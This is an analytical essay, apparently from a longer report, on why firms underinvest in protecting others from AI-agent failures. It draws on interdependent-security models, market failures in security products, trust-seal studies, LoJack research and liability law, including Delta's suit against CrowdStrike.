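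Underspending also depends on how risk falls as spending on precautions rises. If a $50,000 fix removed the risk entirely, the firm would buy it for its own sake, and outsiders would be safe however large their losses might have been. A firm underspends only if there are further precautions that are worth buying when outsiders' losses are counted, but not for the firm's own sake. Whether such precautions exist for agent failures is an empirical question, and nobody has measured how the risk changes with spending.

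The example also leaves out anything that would make the outsiders' losses matter to the firm. If a court made the firm pay all $90 million, it would do best to raise its spending to $900,000. It would also have reason to spend more if customers left careless firms. The outsiders could also pay for the protection themselves, since they would gain about $1.95 million from it on average, more than the $468,000 needed to compensate the firm. But they would have to know in advance that they were at risk and from whom, and then collect the money from one another. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason in June 2026 to offer OpenAI money for better containment.

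This arithmetic holds whether or not anyone could trace the $90 million back to the firm. But it assumes that the failure belongs to one firm, which can lower the probability of that failure by itself. That assumption fits a firm's own losses and traceable outside losses, but it fits system-wide losses poorly, since no trading firm in the flash crash had its own probability of failure that it could have spent money to lower. A model of system-wide losses has to include more than one firm.

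### Two firms that endanger each other

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) begin *Interdependent Security* with the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at either Frankfurt or Heathrow.

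In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each of two identical firms decides whether to pay for protection. An unprotected firm has some chance of causing its own disaster and some chance of passing one to the other firm. Protection removes both risks but doesn't stop a disaster passed on by the other firm. In an example with numbers close to theirs, a disaster costs 100, protection costs 19, and an unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of causing its own disaster and a 0.1 chance of passing one on. The expected costs are then as follows.

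| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects | A: 19, B: 19 | A: 29, B: 20 |
| Firm A does not | A: 20, B: 29 | A: 28, B: 28 |

If neither firm invests in protection, each expects to lose 20 from its own failures. Each also faces a 10 percent chance of losing 100 because of the other firm, but only in the 80 percent of cases where its own failures haven't already caused a disaster. That adds 8, for a total expected loss of 28.

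If Firm B protects, Firm A pays 19 if it also protects and 20 if it doesn't, so it does better to protect. If B doesn't protect, A pays 29 if it protects and 28 if it doesn't, so it does better to save its money. The same holds for B. So there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Either both protect and pay 19 each, or neither does and they pay 28 each.

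Protection is worth less to a firm with a careless neighbour because the neighbour may ruin the firm anyway. In this example, a careless neighbour lowers the value of protection from 20 to 18, so at a price of 19 a firm would buy it only if its neighbour did too. The result depends on Kunreuther and Heal's explicit assumption that a second disaster does no further damage. If losses added up, protection would be worth 20 whatever the neighbour did, and both firms would buy it. The assumption seems reasonable for a bankruptcy or a plane crash, but less so for an AI agent that leaks a few customer records and could leak more later.

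If protection costs 19, the firms mainly need confidence in each other, because each will protect itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If protection costs 25, confidence doesn't help. Both firms would be better off if both protected, paying 25 each instead of 28, but each would then be tempted to drop its protection and pay only 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the firms need a penalty, a payment or a binding agreement to get out of it. An industry association that simply announced which firms had protected themselves could solve the problem at a price of 19 but not at 25.

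The effect of adding more firms depends on how the danger spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so with many airlines the chance that a given bag reaches a given plane shrinks. In this example, protection would still be worth about 18 to an airline, however many careless airlines surrounded it. A computer virus copies itself and can reach every machine on a network. With ten careless neighbours, protection against a virus is worth only about 7, and with fifty, about 0.1. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. If all the others protect themselves, though, protection is still worth the full 20.

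Harmful instructions that pass between AI agents look more like the virus than the bag, since an agent can repeat a message to any number of others and keep its own copy. If so, a firm that joins a large and careless agent ecosystem gets little for its money by being careful alone. (Kunreuther and Heal had no AI agents in mind, and the comparison ignores defences that work at the border between agents, such as refusing messages from strangers.)

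Real firms also differ in size and costs, which can reduce underspending. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give conditions under which a change by some firms leads the others to follow. A big cloud provider might have this effect if it refused to deal with unprotected agents.

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, apply this reasoning to AI agents in finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They conclude that firms exposed to contagion from one another underinvest in prevention, by an amount proportional to how far a failure can spread. By prevention they mean blocking a dangerous action in advance, as when an exchange's gateway rejects any order above a fixed size. They argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when an action is instantaneous and irreversible. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers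 are illustrative, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

### When firms spend too much

Some protection shifts risk onto the neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the next one instead. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random, each has a 10 percent chance of a burglary. If one house has a visible alarm and the burglar avoids it, each of the other nine has about an 11 percent chance. The alarm protects its owner, but the total risk stays the same. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) includes this kind of diversion in its extension of the Gordon–Loeb models.

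*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) extends the same idea to companies facing attackers equipped with AI. An attacker who goes after the most rewarding target will move on when one company strengthens its defences, so each company has a reason to outspend the others, and part of that spending only diverts attacks to other companies. Companies also share too little information about the attacks they see. A campaign against forty companies may look like noise to each of them but be obvious in their combined records. A company that shares its records improves detection for everyone but gets only its own share of the benefit.

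Bono derives mathematically how much a single defender gains by combining signals from its own systems. The claim about many companies goes beyond that model, and Bono presents it as an argument, not a proof. The claim is plausible, and it makes simple statements about underspending look careless, because an industry could spend too much on private defences and too little on shared ones at the same time. But the overspending requires an attacker who chooses among targets. An accident such as a runaway selling program isn't aimed at the weakest firm, so a firm that protects itself against accidents doesn't shift the risk to other firms.

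### How separate efforts combine

Whether firms free ride on one another depends partly on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with city walls. In the total-effort case, everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on all the work put in. In the weakest-link case, each builder is responsible for a stretch of wall, and the enemy will come over the lowest one. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

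The earlier example carries over to total effort. Suppose ten identical firms would each lose $10 million if a shared defence failed, and the chance of failure falls with their combined spending along the same curve as before. No firm wants to add anything once the total reaches $216,000, because after that another dollar saves it less than a dollar. The best total for the group is $900,000. With a hundred such firms they would still stop at $216,000, while the best total would rise to about $3.1 million. If the firms differ, Varian shows that the one with the most to gain per dollar of cost pays for everything and the rest pay nothing. (So extreme a result comes from the simple payoffs he uses, but the tendency is general.)

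In the weakest-link case, the chance of failure depends on whichever of the ten firms spends least, so improving the defence takes an extra dollar from each of them. The group gets ten times the benefit that a single firm does, at ten times the cost, so $216,000 per firm is the best level for both the group and each firm. Identical firms can therefore reach the ideal outcome without outside help.

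When a system's safety depends on the firm that spends least, firms can get stuck at a low level of spending, since none gains by spending more than the lowest spender. Varian considers the highest of the possible equilibria the natural one, and it is the only one if firms choose in turn and can see earlier choices. When firms differ, the firm that gains least per dollar spent sets the level for all of them. Adding firms makes the system less reliable because the lowest spender is likely to spend less.

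In the best-shot case, only one firm's effort counts. The firm with the most to gain relative to its costs makes that effort, and the others free ride. As in the total-effort case, that firm does less than would be best for the group. It also may not be the firm that could do the work most cheaply.

Varian wrote about programmers and system administrators, so applying his cases to AI agents requires inference. Pooled incident reports look like the total effort case, since each firm's records add something to the picture. So does the capacity to absorb a shock, which in the flash crash depended on how much all the intermediaries together could hold. A database that many firms' agents can edit is closer to the weakest link case, because one gullible agent with write permission may be enough to corrupt it. Searching for a flaw in a protocol that everyone uses is mostly a best shot case, since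 one team's discovery lets all the others repair their systems.

Most real protection mixes these types. An agent that ignores instructions from strangers slows an attack even when the agents around it follow them, so the spread of harmful instructions isn't purely a weakest-link problem. The classification still helps in choosing a remedy. Firms in a weakest-link system may need little more than assurance that the others will do their part, but in a total-effort or best-shot system someone has to fund the shortfall.

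### Research that everyone can use

Published research resembles a best-shot public good, whose benefit depends on the largest single contribution, because a second team that repeats a finished study adds much less than the first. Suppose a $1 million study would show how to stop a common failure between AI agents, and the result would be worth $100,000 to each of 50 firms, or $5 million in total. A firm that paid for the whole study would lose $900,000, so no firm would fund it alone.

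If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay $20,000 and come out $80,000 ahead. A firm that stayed out while the other 49 went ahead would do better, keeping the full $100,000. Because every firm hopes to be the one that stays out, the study may never start. A pledge that binds only if all 50 sign would remove the temptation, since a firm that refused would get nothing, but it would also let any one firm block the study.

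The result depends on how evenly the benefits are spread across firms. If one firm ran so many agents that the study was worth $1.5 million to it, that firm would pay for the whole study and the other 49 would benefit for free. So large developers should generally be more willing than small ones to fund research that others can use. This may explain Google DeepMind's share in the June call, though its reputation and its researchers' own interests could explain it equally well.

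Firms also often can't sell the findings. A company that did the study in secret and licensed the method to the other 49 for $50,000 each would take in $2.45 million. Some safety research could pay for itself this way, especially when it produces a tool. A one-sentence finding, such as a warning that a certain message format makes agents obey strangers, is harder to sell because a buyer can't judge its value before hearing it and has no need to pay afterwards. And a shared test for agents from different firms is much less useful if half of the firms can't afford the licence.

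Even without free riding, a firm would undervalue research, because it counts only the losses a study would save the firm itself. In the worked example, the firm's remaining expected loss was $316,000, while the total for everyone was $3.16 million. A study that halved the chance of failure, with spending unchanged, would be worth about $158,000 to the firm and ten times as much to society. The $5 million in the research example counts only what the 50 firms would gain, so it may leave out most of the benefit. Real studies can fail, though, and only evidence can show whether this kind of research repays its cost.

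No firm would sign a pledge to share the cost of research if the findings would hurt the firms. A study of how to prevent collusion, for example, would have hurt the German petrol stations. Their customers would gain from such a study, but each would save only a little on every tank, so each would have a reason to let somebody else pay.

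## Why does the security market mostly sell protection to single firms?

Security companies could in principle address the systemic risks that their customers neglect. A vendor that found a way to prevent failures between agents could sell it to thousands of firms, each paying a small part of the development cost. This would be a viable business only if enough firms were willing to pay for that protection.

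Protection sells easily if the buyer benefits, the seller can exclude people who don't pay, and someone can show the result to a manager or an auditor. A night watchman at a warehouse meets all three conditions. He protects the owner's goods, ignores the warehouse next door, and is visible at the gate. A street lamp outside also deters burglars, but it lights the whole street, so the neighbours benefit without having to pay.

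Managers need to show results, but successful protection leaves little trace. A manager who spends $200,000 and suffers no break-in can't tell whether the money prevented one, but can show the board a passed audit. In a 2010 post, the blog Financial Cryptography discussed research commissioned by Microsoft and the security firm RSA, which concluded that compliance, not security, drives security budgets. The research is old, and companies that sell security paid for it, though they had little to gain from a finding that their customers buy security to satisfy auditors.

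Common security products for AI agents meet the conditions well. Identity products give each agent its own credentials and limit what it can do with them. Filters check an agent's inputs for threats such as hidden instructions in a webpage, and its outputs for leaks such as customer records. Monitoring products record what agents do and raise an alarm about suspicious activity. A firm that buys any of these lowers its own risk, the vendor can cut off a customer who stops paying, and the software produces reports for the auditor.

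These products can also protect outsiders, but how much depends on details the buyer has little reason to care about. A filter on incoming messages protects the buyer, while a filter on outgoing messages also protects everyone the agent deals with. Credentials that only the owner can read help the owner control an agent but don't help a stranger identify the agent's owner. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, call for records that follow agents across systems and show how authority passed from one to the next. (Microsoft funded their paper, and Saadé manages an AI security product at Cisco, so both companies might gain from this proposal.) A buyer might even prefer not to keep records that could later show its agent was at fault.

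Goods that many firms would share do worse.

| What is for sale | Does the buyer gain? | Can the seller shut out non-payers? | Can a manager see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, filtering and monitoring for one firm's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, in reports and alerts |
| Incident data from many firms | Yes, mainly from other firms' records | Yes, if only members can read it | Partly |
| An open testbed for different firms' agents | Somewhat | No, or it wouldn't be open | Yes, in test scores |
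| A study of how large populations of agents behave | Little | Not once it is published | Rarely |

Incident data comes closest to being an ordinary product, since a vendor can charge for access. But a fee keeps out small firms and academics. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that volunteers help to maintain, is free. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used it to examine whether AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws match the incidents that occur.

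Studies of agent populations are the hardest to sell. Suppose a study found that thousands of purchasing agents built on one model would all cancel their orders after the same piece of bad news. A firm that bought the study in secret could cancel its own orders before the others did. It would be paying for that advantage, and would lose it if anyone used the study to prevent the mass cancellation.

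### Buyers who can't judge quality

Even protection that meets these conditions may be poor. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970 with the market for used cars, and *Information Security Economics* gives a simple version. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which are which. An average car is worth $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell it for that, so only lemons remain on sale and the price falls to about $1,000.

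The example assumes a car is worth the same to its buyer as to its owner. If every car were worth 40 percent more to a buyer than to its owner, the average car would be worth $2,100 to buyers, and good cars would sell. Hidden quality therefore does the most harm where buyers gain only modestly from the purchase.

Schneier (2007) applied the idea to security products in *A Security Market for Lemons*. The makers of the Secustick, a USB memory stick, advertised that it erased itself after several wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. Tweakers.net found that it erased nothing, didn't encrypt the data, and had a password anyone could bypass. Schneier, a well-known security expert, couldn't tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better. Good security takes time to design and test, so worse products tend to be cheaper and reach the market first. More than a hundred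 firewalls once competed for customers, and in Schneier's account the winners were easy to install and didn't annoy people.

Reputation disciplines sellers when buyers eventually discover what they bought. A reader of the essay made the fair point that a software company, unlike someone selling a used car, wants to sell the same buyer the next version. But a firm with a weak filter finds out only if an attack gets through and somebody notices, whereas the owner of a bad used car usually finds out within months.

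The buyer is even less likely to notice when a product fails to protect outsiders. When a firm's agent damages someone else's system, the evidence is on that system, as it was with the false tip in Philadelphia. So a vendor's reputation depends mostly on how well it prevents its customers' own losses, much less on how well it prevents harm to outsiders, and hardly at all on how well it prevents system-wide losses.

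Schneier's remedies are warranties and independent tests, but both are difficult here. *Information Security Economics* points out that sometimes even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is, which makes a warranty risky to offer. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and by the time they finish, the vendor has released a new version. Tang and Saadé report that current benchmarks for agents mostly measure capability, accuracy and task completion, while reliability in real use remains poorly understood. Test scores therefore may not tell a buyer which of two agents is safer to connect to a supplier's agent.

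### Trust seals on websites

An outside body could inspect products and certify the good ones. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, for example, awarded seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

Edelman compared the certifiers' membership lists with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also found programs on the sites, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Neither visitors nor certifiers normally saw this information.

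| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, although about 95 percent of them passed. A seal is informative only if good sites obtain it more often than bad ones. In these figures, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

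Edelman explains this as adverse selection, meaning that the worse sites were keener to apply. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, and it earned its fees from the sites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required any member to change anything. Membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. (Edelman applied current ratings to past members, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison.)

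TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. That shows TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it checked the right things. A better objection is that its seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman discloses having sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The result held after controlling for a site's popularity and type, and it also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

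BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its sites failed. With so few sites, the difference between them and uncertified sites could be due to chance. The thorough reviews were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. The stricter certifier lost out to the laxer one, much as good cars left the market in Akerlof's model.

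A seal for safe AI agents would face the same pressure if the agents' makers paid for it and chose who awarded it. An insurer that certifies a firm and then has to pay the firm's claims has more reason to be careful. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, sarahbmyers argues that companies selling AI tools shouldn't grade their own work. Edelman's study suggests that having another company do the grading isn't enough if that company depends on those sellers for income.

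### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Some protection works very well for everyone but still sells badly. LoJack, for example, is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. No mark shows which cars have one, so thieves can't avoid them.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed after LoJack arrived in a market. Thefts fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, Boston's theft rate fell by 50 percent and Newark's by 35 percent. Policing or the economy could explain part of those falls, but if crime in general had been falling, one would expect other crimes to have fallen too, and they didn't change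 appreciably.

The summary's figures show why drivers bought too few of the devices. In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year. The average theft of a car without LoJack cost about $4,000, so each device saved roughly $1,300 a year, nearly all of it for other people. The average loss was only $1,000 when the stolen car had LoJack, so the device saved its owner $3,000, but only if the car was stolen. If the chance of theft was 2 percent a year (an invented figure), the device was worth $60 a year to an owner without theft insurance, or about 4 percent of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimated that owners and their insurers received less than 10 percent of the benefit, and that in high-crime areas an extra device could bring society as much as 15 times what it cost.

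A visible lock or burglar alarm can send a thief to another target. Mexico later provided an unplanned test of LoJack as a visible defence. From 2001, Ford installed it free in certain new models in four Mexican states, under an exclusive agreement, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft risk before and after the program began. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, offsetting nearly a fifth of the reduction. These estimates are valid only if nothing besides the program and local trends changed theft risk. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models.

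LoJack was the same device in both countries, but in Mexico everybody knew which cars had it. The owners of those cars therefore got much more of the benefit, and Ford could use the device to sell cars. The publicity that made LoJack worth buying also shifted some thefts onto other people. Total thefts still fell, so a visible defence isn't necessarily a waste for society.

A gateway that openly rejects unknown agents resembles the visible lock, because an attacker can discover it in seconds and try another firm. Decoy credentials, which are false passwords that a firm plants among its real ones to set off an alarm when anyone uses them, are more like the hidden tracker. If attackers know that some firms plant decoys but not which firms, they have to be careful everywhere, so firms without decoys benefit too.

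The strength of the comparison depends on what happens after the alarm. LoJack led police to thieves and to the workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts, 53 of them in Los Angeles alone. An alarm that only blocks an attacking agent does little to deter the attacker, who can start another. An alarm that lets a model's developer close the attacker's account has some deterrent effect, but an attacker who runs an open model on private machines has no account to close, and neither kind of defence deters accidents.

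### Who describes the threat

Buyers also need to know which threats to worry about, and much of their information comes from people with something to sell. Other sources can be unreliable too. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined the surveys behind widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses and found them unreliable, even though most came from government bodies and analyst firms rather than security vendors.

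Scaling survey answers up to a whole population magnifies errors. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors don't cancel out, because reported losses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate, roughly tripling it.

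Rare crimes make this worse. One survey of 4,000 people appears to have included about three victims of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into giving up a password. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys they examined can't be trusted at all. They also list public claims about the size of cybercrime, ranging from $560 million to $1 trillion. The lowest came from an employee of Cisco, which sells security products, so vendors don't always give the highest figure.

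A case from 2025 fits the suspicion better. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of attacks using ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, and it appeared in a series from the MIT Sloan School of Management. MIT withdrew it after security researchers criticized it for offering no evidence that AI had been involved, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. One critic, Kevin Beaumont, who works on such incidents, wrote that attackers were still mostly getting in with stolen passwords and through devices that nobody had updated (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*).

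One discredited paper can't show how often vendors exaggerate. Better evidence about attackers' use of AI is hard to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, from which researchers can rarely conclude with confidence that AI changed the outcome. The report also notes that AI developers increasingly find attackers, some linked to governments, using their models.

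Researchers can also look at what criminals discuss among themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) drew on large collections of data from the cybercrime underground and found that criminals' use of AI was "prosaic". They used it to automate routine work and existing low-profit schemes, and only already skilled criminals benefited much from AI coding tools. The study appeared in March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from OpenAI's tests and not from the underground. It is therefore good evidence that vendors' most alarming claims about criminals were premature, but it doesn't show much about what agents can now do.

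Vendors' evidence may misrepresent what kinds of danger exist more than how large they are. A vendor sees what happens on its customers' systems and looks for attacks that its products could stop. It would probably record an intrusion at one customer in detail, but it could easily miss a failure in which every customer's agents behaved normally and the combined result was harmful, as in the flash crash. This is an inference from where vendors collect their data, and pooling records from many customers could reveal some such failures.

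### The flaws that vendors publish

Vendors also find and report flaws that endanger everyone. *Information Security Economics* describes two companies, iDefense and Tipping Point, that bought information about new software flaws from the people who discovered them. The companies told the software's maker and their own subscribers at the same time. Subscribers could adjust their firewalls before anyone else, and the maker could then repair the program for all its users, including non-subscribers.

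The arrangement works because subscribers pay for the head start, and this also produces a repair that everyone shares but the company couldn't sell. The same survey cites research by Arora and colleagues, who found that public disclosure made software makers release repairs faster. Attacks rose at first, but the number of reported flaws later declined. The model also creates a bad incentive, since a company that sells early warnings gains if people without them get hurt. It could make its subscriptions more valuable by leaking a flaw.

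Something similar could work for AI agents when the flaw is in a particular piece of software. If a vendor discovered that a common message format let strangers give orders to agents, it could warn its customers first and then tell whoever maintains the format. A repair to the format would protect every agent that uses it. But this approach requires a maintainer who can make the repair, and some failures between agents don't have one. If a thousand firms' purchasing agents all respond sensibly to a shortage and together make it worse, a vendor that notices has no software maker to notify. It can warn its own customers to buy early, but that would worsen the shortage.

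## Who is liable when agents from several firms cause harm together?

When a thousand purchasing agents together make a shortage worse, the victims may have nobody to sue. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others, could give firms an incentive to prevent such harm that the market doesn't. In the earlier worked example, having to pay for outsiders' losses would raise the firm's spending on prevention from $216,000 to $900,000. But liability has this effect only if victims can win their cases and the firm can pay.

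Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes by being careless. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it causes even if it was careful, as people who use explosives do in most American states. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Lawyers often call it strict because the victim needn't prove carelessness, but in US courts a claim that a product's design is defective usually depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care.

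The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the worked example, raising spending from $216,000 to $900,000 costs $684,000 and reduces everyone's expected losses by about $2.16 million, so a firm that stopped at $216,000 would fail Hand's test. Juries rarely see figures like these, so a real case would depend more on industry custom and on what expert witnesses think a sensible firm would have done.

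### Following a claim

Suppose a supplier's agent wrongly reports that flour is running out. Forty firms' purchasing agents read the report, and each orders ten times its usual amount. The warehouse can fill only twenty orders of that size, so the flour does run out. A bakery that ordered normally has to close for a week and loses $30,000.

To win a negligence claim, the bakery must show that the firm it sues owed it a duty of care. This is hard against the forty buyers, since buying a lot of flour isn't normally a wrong against the next customer. The supplier may owe a duty to people it expects to rely on its stock reports, but the bakery never read the report.

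The bakery must then show fault. The supplier may have been careless in letting its agent publish unchecked stock figures. The buyers' agents did roughly what a prudent human buyer would do on hearing of a shortage. A court might blame a firm for not limiting order sizes, but the firm could reply that its agent had passed every test and that nobody could have predicted how the other thirty-nine would act. Tang and Saadé point out that liability has traditionally relied on foreseeability, authorization and control, and that agents complicate all three.

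Causation is a bigger problem, because courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If any one buyer had not ordered, the bakery would still have had thirty-nine large orders and flour for only twenty, so each buyer can truthfully say that the bakery would have closed anyway.

Judges have found ways around this problem in some cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court held both responsible unless one could show that the other had done it. Courts have also sometimes held polluters liable when their discharges did damage only in combination. But the bakery would still have to prove that each buyer had been careless, as both hunters had been.

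Even then, the bakery has lost only money. American and English courts usually refuse to make a careless party pay a stranger for purely financial loss, partly because such losses can spread without limit. A driver who crashes on a bridge pays for the other car, but not for sales lost by shops on the far side. If the agents had caused a power surge that burned out the bakery's oven, the bakery could claim for the oven and usually for the sales lost while it was broken.

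The supplier is the best party for the bakery to sue, because there would have been no rush without the false report. If the agents had reacted to a genuine dip in stock, the bakery would have no such defendant, and the loss would be close to a pure system-wide loss. In either case, suing forty firms would cost far more than $30,000.

If several firms are liable, the victim may be able to collect the full damages from any one of them, which then has to recover the others' shares. This rule, called joint and several liability, protects victims when some defendants are bankrupt or untraceable. Many US states have restricted it, so a defendant may owe damages only in proportion to its own fault.

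### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Causation was much simpler in the outage of July 2024. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon software that crashed customers' Windows computers, and it acknowledged that the update was to blame. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The loss fell outside CrowdStrike but could be traced to it, although the outage struck many firms at once because they all ran the same product.

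Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Its main obstacle is their contract, which limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company could owe less than $10 million at most (Fortune, 2024), or about 2 percent of what Delta wants. Such terms are common. A commentator quoted by Security Management expected most security vendors' contracts to leave a customer like Delta with a "nominal victory" that cost more to win than it paid.

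Georgia also has an economic loss rule, which generally stops a party to a contract from getting around the contract's terms by suing for negligence when it has lost only money. Delta therefore needs claims that fall outside both the rule and the cap. It alleges gross negligence, a more serious failure of care, because courts often refuse to let a grossly negligent party rely on a liability cap. It also alleges computer trespass, because it had opted out of automatic updates.

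CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed on 16 May 2025. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. Ellerbe rejected at least part of the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. She was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule.

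Newspapers reported this ruling as both a victory and a disaster for Delta. It was an early decision about which claims could continue, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia court may dismiss a claim at that stage only if it is certain the claim can't succeed. CrowdStrike wrote in a June 2026 quarterly report that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still going on. If the case reaches trial, the parties will also argue over Delta's share of the blame. CrowdStrike and Microsoft attribute the airline's slow recovery to its old computer systems and its refusal of help.

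Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no liability cap limited their claims, but they have fared worse than the airline. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 law, stops states from enforcing their own rules on airline services. According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, the judge added that software vendors exposed to such claims would probably charge airlines more. That is probably true, but prices that included the cost of outages would also give airlines a reason to prefer vendors that test their updates.

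The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May with the single word "affirmed" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026). The 1978 law is specific to airlines, so we can learn little from the ruling about how outsiders would fare in a suit against the owner of an AI agent.

The outage and related matters still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026, according to the combined figures in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, and the June report. That total excludes the discounts and free products it gave customers. The settlements it offered some customers were too small to affect its accounts, and insurance covered them entirely. Private deals may conceal other payments. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that, in a separate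 dispute, United Airlines' insurer claims third parties have already compensated United in full, though the insurer has an obvious interest in saying so.

A bill of $196 million gives a company good reason to test its next update, even if little of the money reaches the people who were stranded. But CrowdStrike faced that bill because everybody knew whose update it was, while the forty buyers of flour would face no comparable bill.

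### Firms that can't pay, and firms that nobody finds

A victim who wins in court can collect no more than the defendant owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for all the harm it may cause, so it has no reason to distinguish a loss that would just bankrupt it from one ten times larger.

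In the worked example, a failure costs the firm $10 million and outsiders $90 million. Suppose the firm is strictly liable but has only $40 million in assets. After its own loss, it has $30 million left to pay victims who have lost $90 million, so it plans for a loss of $40 million instead of $100 million. The earlier spending condition becomes (1 + z/$100,000)² = 40, and the firm spends about $532,000.

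Difficulty in tracing harm has a similar effect. Suppose the firm has ample assets, but victims can trace only one in four outside losses to it. It then expects to pay a quarter of $90 million, or $22.5 million, on top of its own $10 million. The condition becomes (1 + z/$100,000)² = 32.5, and the firm spends about $470,000.

| Strict liability in the worked example | Spending | Chance of failure | Total expected cost to everyone |
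|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $216,000 | 3.16% | $3.38 million |
| Full liability, ample assets | $900,000 | 1% | $1.9 million |
| Assets of $40 million | $532,000 | 1.58% | $2.11 million |
| One loss in four traced, ample assets | $470,000 | 1.75% | $2.22 million |
| Assets of $40 million and one loss in four traced | $318,000 | 2.39% | $2.71 million |

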